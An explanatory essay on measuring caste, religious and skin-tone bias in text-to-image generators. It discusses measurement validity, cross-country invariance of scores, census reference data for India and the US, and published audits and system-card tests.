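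An auditor can tell what a surgeon should be wearing, because hygiene requires a surgical cap. To judge pictures of office workers, the auditor would also need to know how Indian Muslims usually dress at work. Tests of this kind don't show whether Muslims appear when a user asks only for "a surgeon". For such neutral prompts, skin tone still has a real advantage as a measure over religion and caste.

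### Surnames and places

Surnames and place names are closer to what users type, and the US census audit relied on both. They can reveal a bias that doesn't appear when the prompt says "Dalit". But a name usually suggests several things at once, such as caste, religion, region and class, so an auditor can't easily tell which one changed the picture.

A generator may also fail to connect a name with the intended group. Suppose that it draws a broom in 50% of pictures of people it treats as low-caste and 10% of pictures of everyone else, but treats only four in five names as the auditor intended. These numbers are invented, though the four in five is close to the rate at which Sankaran and colleagues' participants placed the men in the intended caste. The auditor would find:

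low-caste names: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

high-caste names: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

The measured gap between surnames is 24 percentage points, but the gap between the castes the generator actually assigned is 40. A small difference between surnames is therefore weak evidence that a generator treats castes alike. Singh and colleagues add that bias can appear without any surname or caste label, in who is shown doing which task.

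Place names in prompts work best for testing how a generator depicts a region. When Qadri and colleagues asked for images of people spending their day in Peshawar, a Pakistani participant expected old markets and carved woodwork but saw a dusty street with a few rickshaws. This is a fair test of how the generator depicts Peshawar but a poor test of how it depicts Muslims, because the picture could reflect ideas about Pakistan, poverty or Islam.

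### Local viewers

Local viewers notice errors that a list of categories would miss. Bangladeshi participants told Qadri and colleagues that the saris looked Indian and that pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day had Hindi writing on them. A Dalit academic pointed out that a picture of "a Dalit family celebrating Diwali" showed an upper-caste celebration. Only participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes about Dalits in detail, so it isn't enough to recruit "Indians" without regard to caste.

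*Grillz on a hijabi* (2025) is a study in which girls made fashion pictures with image generators. One participant objected that a woman in a hijab had her fringe showing, an error that software that only counts headscarves would miss. Another complained that the women in hijabs always had white skin. A skin tone score could detect that bias if the prompt specified a hijab.

A picture can include a correct religious symbol and still represent the religion badly. Hindu participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) said that generators reduced complex deities to dramatic stereotypes and left out less popular traditions. An auditor who only counted such pictures as "Hindu" would miss these problems.

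Jha and colleagues used annotators who lived in the United States but identified with different nationalities. The annotators didn't know which nationality the prompt had named, so they couldn't mark a stereotype just because they expected it. But they may have overlooked signs that only people in Dhaka or Lagos would recognise. Viewers seem to be better at identifying members of their own group. In *The India Face Set*, American and Indian participants sorted Indian and white faces, and each group was more accurate with faces like its own.

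Even annotators with local knowledge can't determine the religion of the man in the plain shirt. If ten Indian annotators agree that a dark-skinned man with a broom is Dalit, their agreement shows that they share an association, which may be the stereotype the auditor is looking for. It is more useful to ask annotators what a picture implies and whether its details are right.

Focus groups are also small and selective. Qadri and colleagues required participants to speak English and didn't recruit systematically by caste or class. They acknowledge that their participants were probably mostly urban and upper-class.

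### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can label thousands of images cheaply. Alsudais tested whether three of them could judge how well a picture matches its prompt. The three were CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. The table shows average scores, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Pictures with traditional dress | Other pictures |
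|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.51 | 32.83 |
| ALIGN | 26.63 | 24.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.96 | 74.44 |

CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini all gave higher scores to pictures showing traditional dress, although no prompt had asked for it. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave slightly higher scores to pictures without traditional dress, but CLIP still gave higher scores to those with it.

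The higher scores are reasonable in one sense, because a robe and headdress are at least some evidence that a jogger comes from Saudi Arabia, while a tracksuit could be worn by a jogger from anywhere. But scoring images this way automates the circular count. A developer who used these scores to select or train a generator would push it towards putting Saudi joggers in robes. Newer scoring models may judge better, but a tracksuit would still give them no evidence of nationality.

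Software can also report things that aren't in a picture. When Jha and colleagues tried captioning software in place of annotators, it produced "cow" and "elephant" for pictures of Indians that didn't necessarily contain either. An auditor should ask a model whether the person is wearing a skullcap, which people can check, rather than whether the person is Muslim.

### The danger of labelling people

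A program that sorts generated people by religion or caste would work just as readily on photographs of real people. An employer could run it on job applications, as Ghosh warned about caste, and the police could run it on pictures of a protest. Published collections of labelled faces create a similar risk, because anyone can use them to train a classifier. Katti and Arun published 1,647 Indian faces with regional labels to study perception. They found 1,188 of the faces by searching the internet for typical names.

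Low accuracy does little to prevent discrimination. A landlord who wants to avoid southerners may not care that the software is wrong about one applicant in three, and applicants it wrongly labels as southerners lose the flat too. People already discriminate by appearance without software. According to Ghosh and colleagues, people from northeast India, many of whom resemble East Asians, faced racist remarks during the COVID-19 pandemic, including accusations that they had brought the virus.

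Ghosh and colleagues decline to recommend collecting more data from Indigenous people to improve the pictures, a practice they call "extractivist". Instead, they suggest that generators offer several different pictures or ask for more detail when a prompt is vague.

The argument for measuring caste and religious bias is that it is likely to persist otherwise. An ordinary audit of gender and skin tone would have missed the lack of collared shirts in Ghosh's pictures of low-caste people. A developer who refuses on principle to test for caste or religion also has no figures for answering complaints from Dalits or Muslims.

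The strength of the objection depends on the method. It is strong against classifiers trained on photographs of real people, which also work worst because caste has no reliable facial sign. Surname lists are less dangerous but can still expose families, so Singh and colleagues keep theirs secret. The objection is weak against naming the group in the prompt. An auditor can count skullcaps in generated images of surgeons without using photographs of real Muslims or learning anything about them.

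## Whether the same score means the same thing in different countries

Skin tone scores put pictures of Brazilians and Indians on one scale, but a generator that scores 0.75 for variety of skin tone in both cases may not represent both populations equally well. That depends on how skin tone relates to social groups in each country. When people rate the skin tones, it also depends on whether they would give the same face the same rating.

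### What the score is meant to measure

Researchers often want to measure something they can't observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call this a construct. Researchers have to infer it from something observable, such as income, and this can mislead them. For example, an artist with a small income but a fortune has a higher status than the income suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct.

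An instrument can measure skin tone with some error, as it can height but not status. An auditor who claims only that a generator's faces run from step 3 to step 6 on the Monk scale is making a modest claim. But readers usually take such scores as evidence of whether the generator represents a society fairly, and fair representation is a construct, which can't be measured directly.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, which here is fair representation in all the senses people give it. The second is a specific definition, such as an even spread of skin tones in response to neutral prompts. The third is the instruments, such as Balestri's software and the Monk scale, and the fourth is the measurements, such as Gemini's average of 4.56.

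Critics who want auditors to measure caste object to defining bias by skin tone. A better lighting correction wouldn't satisfy them, because it only makes the measurement of skin tone more accurate. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to debate definitions separately from measuring instruments, partly so that people who aren't engineers can join in. For example, a Dalit activist may have a strong opinion on what a fair set of pictures of India would contain without having one on colour formulas.

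Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to check validity, and skin tone scores do better on some than others. The scores have face validity, meaning they look plausible, because a generator that draws only pale people scores low for variety. They do worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover every relevant part of what it is meant to measure, because they leave out religion, dress and occupation. They are also weak on discriminant validity, which requires a measure not to pick up unrelated things, because make-up and lighting affect the scores.

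Convergent validity means agreement with other sound measures of the same construct. Balestri's three scales all rate the people in Gemini's images as darker than those in GPT's, but this is weak evidence of convergent validity because all three scales use the same pixels. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures with a shared flaw can create false confidence. Testing predictive validity would be more informative. An auditor could ask viewers in Mumbai and São Paulo whether a set of pictures includes people like them, then check how well the skin tone scores predict the answers in each city.

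A measure can also be valid for one group and misleading for another. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selects American patients for extra medical care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated them as a sign of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. The same predicted cost therefore indicated a different state of health depending on the patient's race. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

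A measure has measurement invariance across countries if the same score means the same thing in each. Wallach and colleagues don't use the term in their framework, but they similarly require researchers to recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

### Three levels of comparability

Psychologists who compare countries usually distinguish three levels of invariance. A simple equation helps to explain them:

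score = a + b × representation + error

Here "representation" means how fully the pictures include the groups that a society recognises and ranks. The number a is the score a generator would get with no representation, and b is how much the score rises as representation improves.

Configural invariance is the weakest level. For a skin tone score, it requires only that more variety indicate better representation in both countries, which means b is above zero in each. This is plausible for Brazil and India, because a generator that draws only fair-skinned people leaves out a large part of each population.

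Metric invariance requires b to be the same in both countries, so that a rise of 0.1 means the same improvement in each. This is doubtful for Brazil and India. In Brazil, skin colour predicts schooling better than the census categories do, so a generator that adds darker people probably adds people whom society treats worse. In India, skin tone overlaps so much between castes that a generator could add darker people without adding any Dalits.

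To compare average scores between countries, auditors need scalar invariance, which requires the intercept, a, to be the same as well. Suppose a generator draws only Brahmins, but from every part of India. The people in its images could range from pale Kashmiris to much darker Tamils, so it would get a high score while leaving out most Indians. In a country where nearly everyone in the excluded group is darker than the rest of the population, leaving that group out would make the score much lower.

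Psychologists test for invariance by asking several questions about the same concept in each country. They fit one statistical model that lets a and b differ between countries and another that forces them to be equal, then check whether the second fits clearly worse. An auditor can't do this with a single skin tone score. The test would need several measures, such as variety in skin tone, clothing and setting, for many generators. None of the audits described so far includes such a test, so anyone who uses their scores to compare representation across countries is assuming that the same score means the same thing in each country.

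Auditors can more safely compare scores within one country. If two generators are given the same prompts about India and the same software scores both, a difference in score shows which one produces the wider range of skin tones, though not which one represents India better.

### The same faces in five countries

Invariance can also fail when people rate the faces. The same equation applies, with actual skin tone in place of representation. Suppose raters in one country place two faces at steps 4 and 8 on the Monk scale. Raters in a second country, who judge every face one step lighter, would choose 3 and 7. The gap is still four steps, but the two countries' averages are no longer comparable. Raters in a third country, who avoid the ends of the scale, might choose 5 and 7, which halves the gap.

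Schumann and colleagues tested this with photographs of 19 people whose skin tones cover the whole Monk scale. A photographer took all the pictures of each person within four hours, so that nobody's skin had time to tan or fade. Ellis Monk then chose the picture that best showed each person's skin tone and approved its score.

The first raters were five professional photographers in India and five in the United States. Schumann and colleagues preferred photographers to dermatologists because some dermatologists in a pilot study had tried to judge the skin underneath people's clothes, which suggests that "skin tone" can mean different things to different professions.

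The photographers rated well-lit pictures first and badly lit ones about a week later. For one person, whom Monk had placed at step 6, the Indian photographers mostly chose steps 3 to 5 and the Americans steps 5 to 7. The two groups differed significantly on three pictures. This is weak evidence by itself, because Schumann and colleagues ran 36 such tests, and about two would be significant by chance.

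Their full results suggest another pattern, assuming that every test compares the two countries in the same order. For people whom Monk had placed at steps 2 to 5, the Indian photographers tended to choose lighter steps than the Americans in 15 of 18 pictures. For people at steps 7 to 10, they tended to choose darker steps in 10 of 12. This would be a difference in b rather than a, because the Indian photographers would be spreading the same faces over a wider range. With only five photographers per country, one or two people with unusual rating habits could have produced this pattern.

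In the main study, five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated every picture, so each picture had 25 ratings. Annotators within each country agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the faces) of 0.86 to 0.94.

High agreement within countries doesn't guarantee agreement between them. If every Indian annotator chose 4 for a face and every Ghanaian annotator chose 6, both countries would show perfect internal agreement. Schumann and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the five countries. They found one again with 86,809 faces from ordinary internet photographs, though with so many faces even a tiny difference would be significant. They don't report the average gap in steps for either test, so it is hard to judge how much the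 country matters in practice.

The median rating across all annotators was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance was 0.78 steps in both good and bad light. One step is a loose standard, though, because the scale is so uneven.

Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators in each of five regions, which gives at least ten ratings per picture instead of the usual three. One per region is probably enough if the lighting is good. They also suggest that a company consider annotators from the region where it knows people will use its product.

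The two recommendations suit different purposes. A mixed group produces a score close to Monk's intended one, which an auditor can use to compare pictures of Indians with pictures of Brazilians. Indian annotators would better reflect how Indians see the pictures, but their scores might not be comparable with scores from Brazil. An auditor could use both groups and have each rate Monk's 19 people as well, to estimate how differently the groups use the scale. Schumann and colleagues have released those photographs and ratings, but large-scale annotation is expensive, and theirs cost about $780,000.

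Software applies the same rule to a picture wherever it runs, which removes the differences between raters. Cho and colleagues used it to match average skin pixels to the nearest Monk colour, but Schumann and colleagues advise against simply doing this. When Schumann and colleagues tried it, the skin-detection program missed parts of faces, especially dark ones, and the scores were still inaccurate when they selected a patch of skin by hand. Balestri's colour correction deals with part of this problem, but no software can show whether viewers in Chennai and Chicago perceive the same tone.

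### Distance from a census

An auditor also needs a standard to compare the scores with, and the right standard differs between countries. Total variation distance, which the US census audit used, works with any reference distribution:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of generated people in group x, and Q(x) is that group's share in the reference distribution. The result is the smallest share of images that would have to move to another group for P to match Q.

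Suppose that a generator's people are 40% white, 10% Black, 40% Asian and 10% Hispanic, and that the reference shares are 60%, 12%, 6% and 22%. The differences are 20, 2, 34 and 12 points, which add up to 68, so the distance is 0.34. Against a different population with shares of 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, the same images have a distance of only 0.20. (All these shares are invented.)

The prompts in that audit, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (November 2026), named 50 occupations, 50 American places (as in "a person from Baltimore") and 50 surnames. Each of three generators produced 100 images per prompt, about 45,000 in total. The table shows the average distance from US census figures.

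| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

A small part of these distances is due to chance. A generator that chose people at random according to the first set of reference shares above would still show a distance of about 0.06 in a typical batch of 100 images. This is far too small to explain the gap between Stable Diffusion and the other two.

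Stable Diffusion was furthest from the US census for every type of prompt. Compared with the census, it drew more Asian people in some jobs, including CEOs and actors, and fewer Hispanic people for every type of prompt. The auditors note that its racial mix looks more like the world's population than America's. Stable Diffusion would rank last of the three generators by closeness to the US census but first by range of skin tones. An auditor in another country could rank the three differently again using the same images.

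The method also reflects US law. The auditors chose occupations, places and surnames because US courts and agencies already accept them as evidence of discrimination in hiring, lending and the drawing of voting districts. They avoid setting a racial target, partly because US courts have ruled against racial balancing. India's constitution allows caste quotas, so an Indian auditor could more easily treat a fixed share as a goal. The auditors say other countries would need their own prompts and reference data.

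### What India could use as a standard

For caste, an auditor can get only the population shares of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes from the censuses India has held since independence. Everyone else is grouped together, including both Brahmins and poor artisan castes.

The 2027 census should add more detail. Counting has already finished in some snow-bound areas. According to the timetable Ranjan reports, enumerators began going door to door in Goa, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and most of Uttarakhand on 1 December 2026, ahead of the main count in January. The count in Manipur, where there has been violence, has no date yet.

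The questionnaire has 40 questions, which cover religion, mother tongue, occupation, membership of a Scheduled Caste or Tribe, and caste, as listed in The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026). Enumerators write down whatever caste people give instead of choosing from a list. This was still the plan when online responses opened in four states in mid-November, according to Jagran's *अब घर बैठे खुद करें अपनी जनगणना* (2026).

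Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician of India, told Ranjan that this puts the data at risk. He said India has over 4 million castes and sub-castes, a count that presumably includes variant spellings and local names, since most scholars speak of thousands of jatis. A 2011 government survey also had no list, and statisticians couldn't turn its answers into meaningful numbers. Sen would have preferred a single question with four options: Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, Other Backward Class or other. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, similarly argues that the results won't be usable for the Other Backward Classes or for people outside all the reserved categories.

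Auditors also disagree about whether to use a short list or an open question. A short list makes answers easy to total but hides most of the differences between jatis. An open question records the names people use but may leave statisticians with millions of answers to sort. Officials could match those answers to the official lists afterwards, though the lists vary by state. The figures for the Scheduled Castes and Tribes should be more reliable because these groups have their own question.

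Even perfect caste figures would supply only Q(x). To calculate the distance, an auditor also needs P(x), the share of generated people in each caste, and can't determine that from pictures made with a neutral prompt.

The census could be more useful for prompts that name a caste. An auditor could request 100 pictures of "a Dalit person at work", sort them by broad type of job, and compare the result with the jobs that members of the Scheduled Castes report in the census. Here P and Q both concern occupation, which a picture can show. If, say, 15% of Scheduled Caste workers had office jobs and the generator drew none, the auditor could measure the bias Ghosh noticed. The comparison would be imperfect because the Scheduled Castes exclude Dalit Christians and Muslims. A developer might also reasonably want to show a higher share of Dalit professionals than the census records.

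### "A stereotypical Indian person"

OpenAI's March 2025 system card sorts generated people into seven races: white, Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian. It classed 2% of the individuals drawn by the new generator as Indian.

The card's entropy measure treats Indians as one race, so the same score means different things for India and the United States, a clear failure of invariance. A hundred pictures of Americans would score 0 if they all showed white people, leaving out a large part of the population. A hundred pictures of Indians would also score 0 if the software correctly labelled everyone as Indian, whether the pictures showed a mix of people such as Tamil fishermen, Sikh pilots and Naga students or the same Brahmin clerk every time.

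OpenAI also tested for what it calls "ahistorical and unrealistic bias", where the generator changes people's characteristics against the user's intention. Its two example prompts are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The score is how often the people in the pictures have the expected characteristics. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and the new generator 97%. OpenAI expects these prompts to produce no variation, because it considers realistic pictures of such people "demographically uniform".

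A test can reasonably expect every picture of the American founding fathers to show the same skin tone, because they were all white men. Indians differ in gender, skin tone, religion and caste. If the test also expects every picture of an Indian to show the same skin tone, it gives a higher score to a generator that leaves out most of the country.

More charitably, the test may require only that the person look Indian, since OpenAI describes the Indian prompt as a check that the generator doesn't change the person's race. The prompt also asks for a stereotype, and a user who wants one, perhaps for a lesson about prejudice, should get a narrow result. Google's failure with Gemini a year earlier showed why a company would want such a test.

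A generator can earn the same score by getting a historical fact right, as with "The founding fathers", or by reproducing a common image, as with "A stereotypical Indian person". Replacing the second prompt with "a person from India" would make the test more useful, because OpenAI could then expect everyone to look Indian while also expecting men and women, a range of skin tones and several kinds of dress.

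OpenAI doesn't present its classes as a standard for every country. It says its choices may not match the population of any particular region, and that it eventually wants results for vague prompts to be "more localized to any one user's particular location". A user in Lagos who asked for "a doctor" would then presumably see mostly Nigerian doctors. For India, OpenAI would have to decide what to localise. A generator that gave every Indian user the same upper-caste Hindu doctor would be local in one sense but still leave out most Indians. OpenAI's newer system cards don't include demographic results, so readers can't judge its progress towards this goal.

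### Two generators with the same skin tone score

A single score can hide a lot. Suppose two generators each draw 100 pictures for "a person from India". Before drawing, each one expands the prompt into a longer description that states the person's religion and job. The auditor can read these descriptions and so doesn't have to guess religion from clothes, which would be circular.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
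|---|---|---|
| Skin tone: light, medium, dark, very dark | 25, 50, 25, 0 | 25, 50, 25, 0 |
| Religion: Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Sikh | 80, 14, 3, 3 | 98, 2, 0, 0 |
| Work: farm or manual, shop or service, office, none | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0, 10, 90, 0 |
| Skin tone entropy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Religion entropy | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Work entropy | 0.92 | 0.23 |

Generator A's images include farmers, shopkeepers and religious minorities, while generator B draws almost only Hindu office workers. An auditor who measured only skin tone would call the two equal, because both have a skin tone entropy of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

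Generator A's religion entropy of 0.48 looks mediocre, although its religious mix is close to India's. To reach 1, it would have to draw as many Sikhs as Hindus. Equal shares may be a reasonable standard for skin tone, but few people would want them for religion in India. Total variation distance works better here because it compares each generator's mix with a chosen reference. If A's mix is the reference, A scores 0 and B scores (18 + 12 + 3 + 3)/200, or 0.18.

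### A shared core with local additions

One remedy is for auditors to measure a few things, such as skin tone and gender, with the same prompts and software in every country, and to add other measures country by country. For India, they could add prompts that name castes and religions, and for Israel, prompts that name Jews and Arabs. They would compare countries only on what the shared measures capture directly, such as the range of skin tones. They would use the additions to compare generators within one country or to follow one generator over time.

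Someone has to choose the local categories, and a national list can hide regional differences, such as how strongly people insist on marriage within caste. Wallach and colleagues separate defining a concept from building the instrument that measures it. Under that approach, Dalit groups, Muslim groups and people from several regions could help decide what counts as fair representation, and engineers could then work out how to measure it.

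This approach costs more than running one program everywhere, and a company with users in 150 countries is unlikely to pay for 150 full sets of tests. It could start with the countries where it has the most users, which for OpenAI would include India.

### Targets that users choose

*Who Defines Fairness?* (April 2026) describes a system that lets users set the standard. A user asks for pictures of doctors and chooses a target, such as equal shares or the actual make-up of the profession in the United States. A language model looks up the figures and provides them with sources and a confidence level. It then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and the system divides the images among these prompts to match the target.

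The researchers tried this with 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as "a smiling person". Without a target, Stable Diffusion Realistic Vision gave 69% of people in high-status jobs skin of Fitzpatrick type II, and under 2% the two darkest types. With a target of equal shares, type II fell to 27% and the two darkest types rose to 30%. To measure the remaining gap, the researchers added up the squared differences between actual and target shares:

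alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Across all the jobs, the error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Two earlier methods for making pictures more diverse raised it above 0.3, because they made most people dark-skinned regardless of the job. The researchers' explanation is that captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so a prompt for dark skin has a strong effect and a prompt for light skin has hardly any.

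For occupations in this test, the language model sets targets for racial groups, but the researchers measure the results as light, medium and dark skin. Equal numbers of white, Black and Asian doctors would not necessarily produce equal numbers of each skin tone. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that changing the target shifts skin tone in a predictable way.

The mismatch would be worse for caste. If an Indian user wanted 17% of the doctors to be Dalit, matching the population share that Sambasivan and colleagues give, the system could ask for "a Dalit doctor" in 17 of 100 prompts. But a skin tone score couldn't confirm that the doctors were recognisable as Dalits or that the pictures treated them fairly. The generator might also change more than the user wanted, as when it moved a Dalit professor's class outdoors. The researchers mention this risk but didn't measure it.

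If the user instead asked for the actual caste mix of Indian doctors, the language model might find no reliable figures. Unless the user specified something else, the system would then default to balancing the images by skin tone instead of caste, with equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick types.

User-chosen targets make the standard visible, so people can argue about it. But many users will never set a target, so the generator's default still matters for them. A user can also choose a target that leaves a group out.

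### Profiles instead of a ranking

The simplest remedy is to publish several results side by side without combining them. Each of the two invented generators would have separate rows for skin tone, religion and work, so a buyer could see at once that B draws almost only Hindu office workers. A school in Delhi might care most about religion and caste, while an advertising agency in São Paulo might care most about skin tone.

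To produce a single ranking, someone has to decide how much each row counts. The overall winner among the three generators in the census audit would depend on how heavily closeness to the census is weighted against variety of skin tone. The auditors acknowledge that a combined score would be easier to use, but think it would lose necessary detail.

A company can advertise the best row of its profile and ignore the others. Auditors can make this harder by announcing the rows before testing and publishing all of them. They should also mark which rows readers can compare between countries. Readers could compare the range of measured skin tones if the software and prompts were the same, but not a score for how a generator depicts Dalits, since most countries have no equivalent group.
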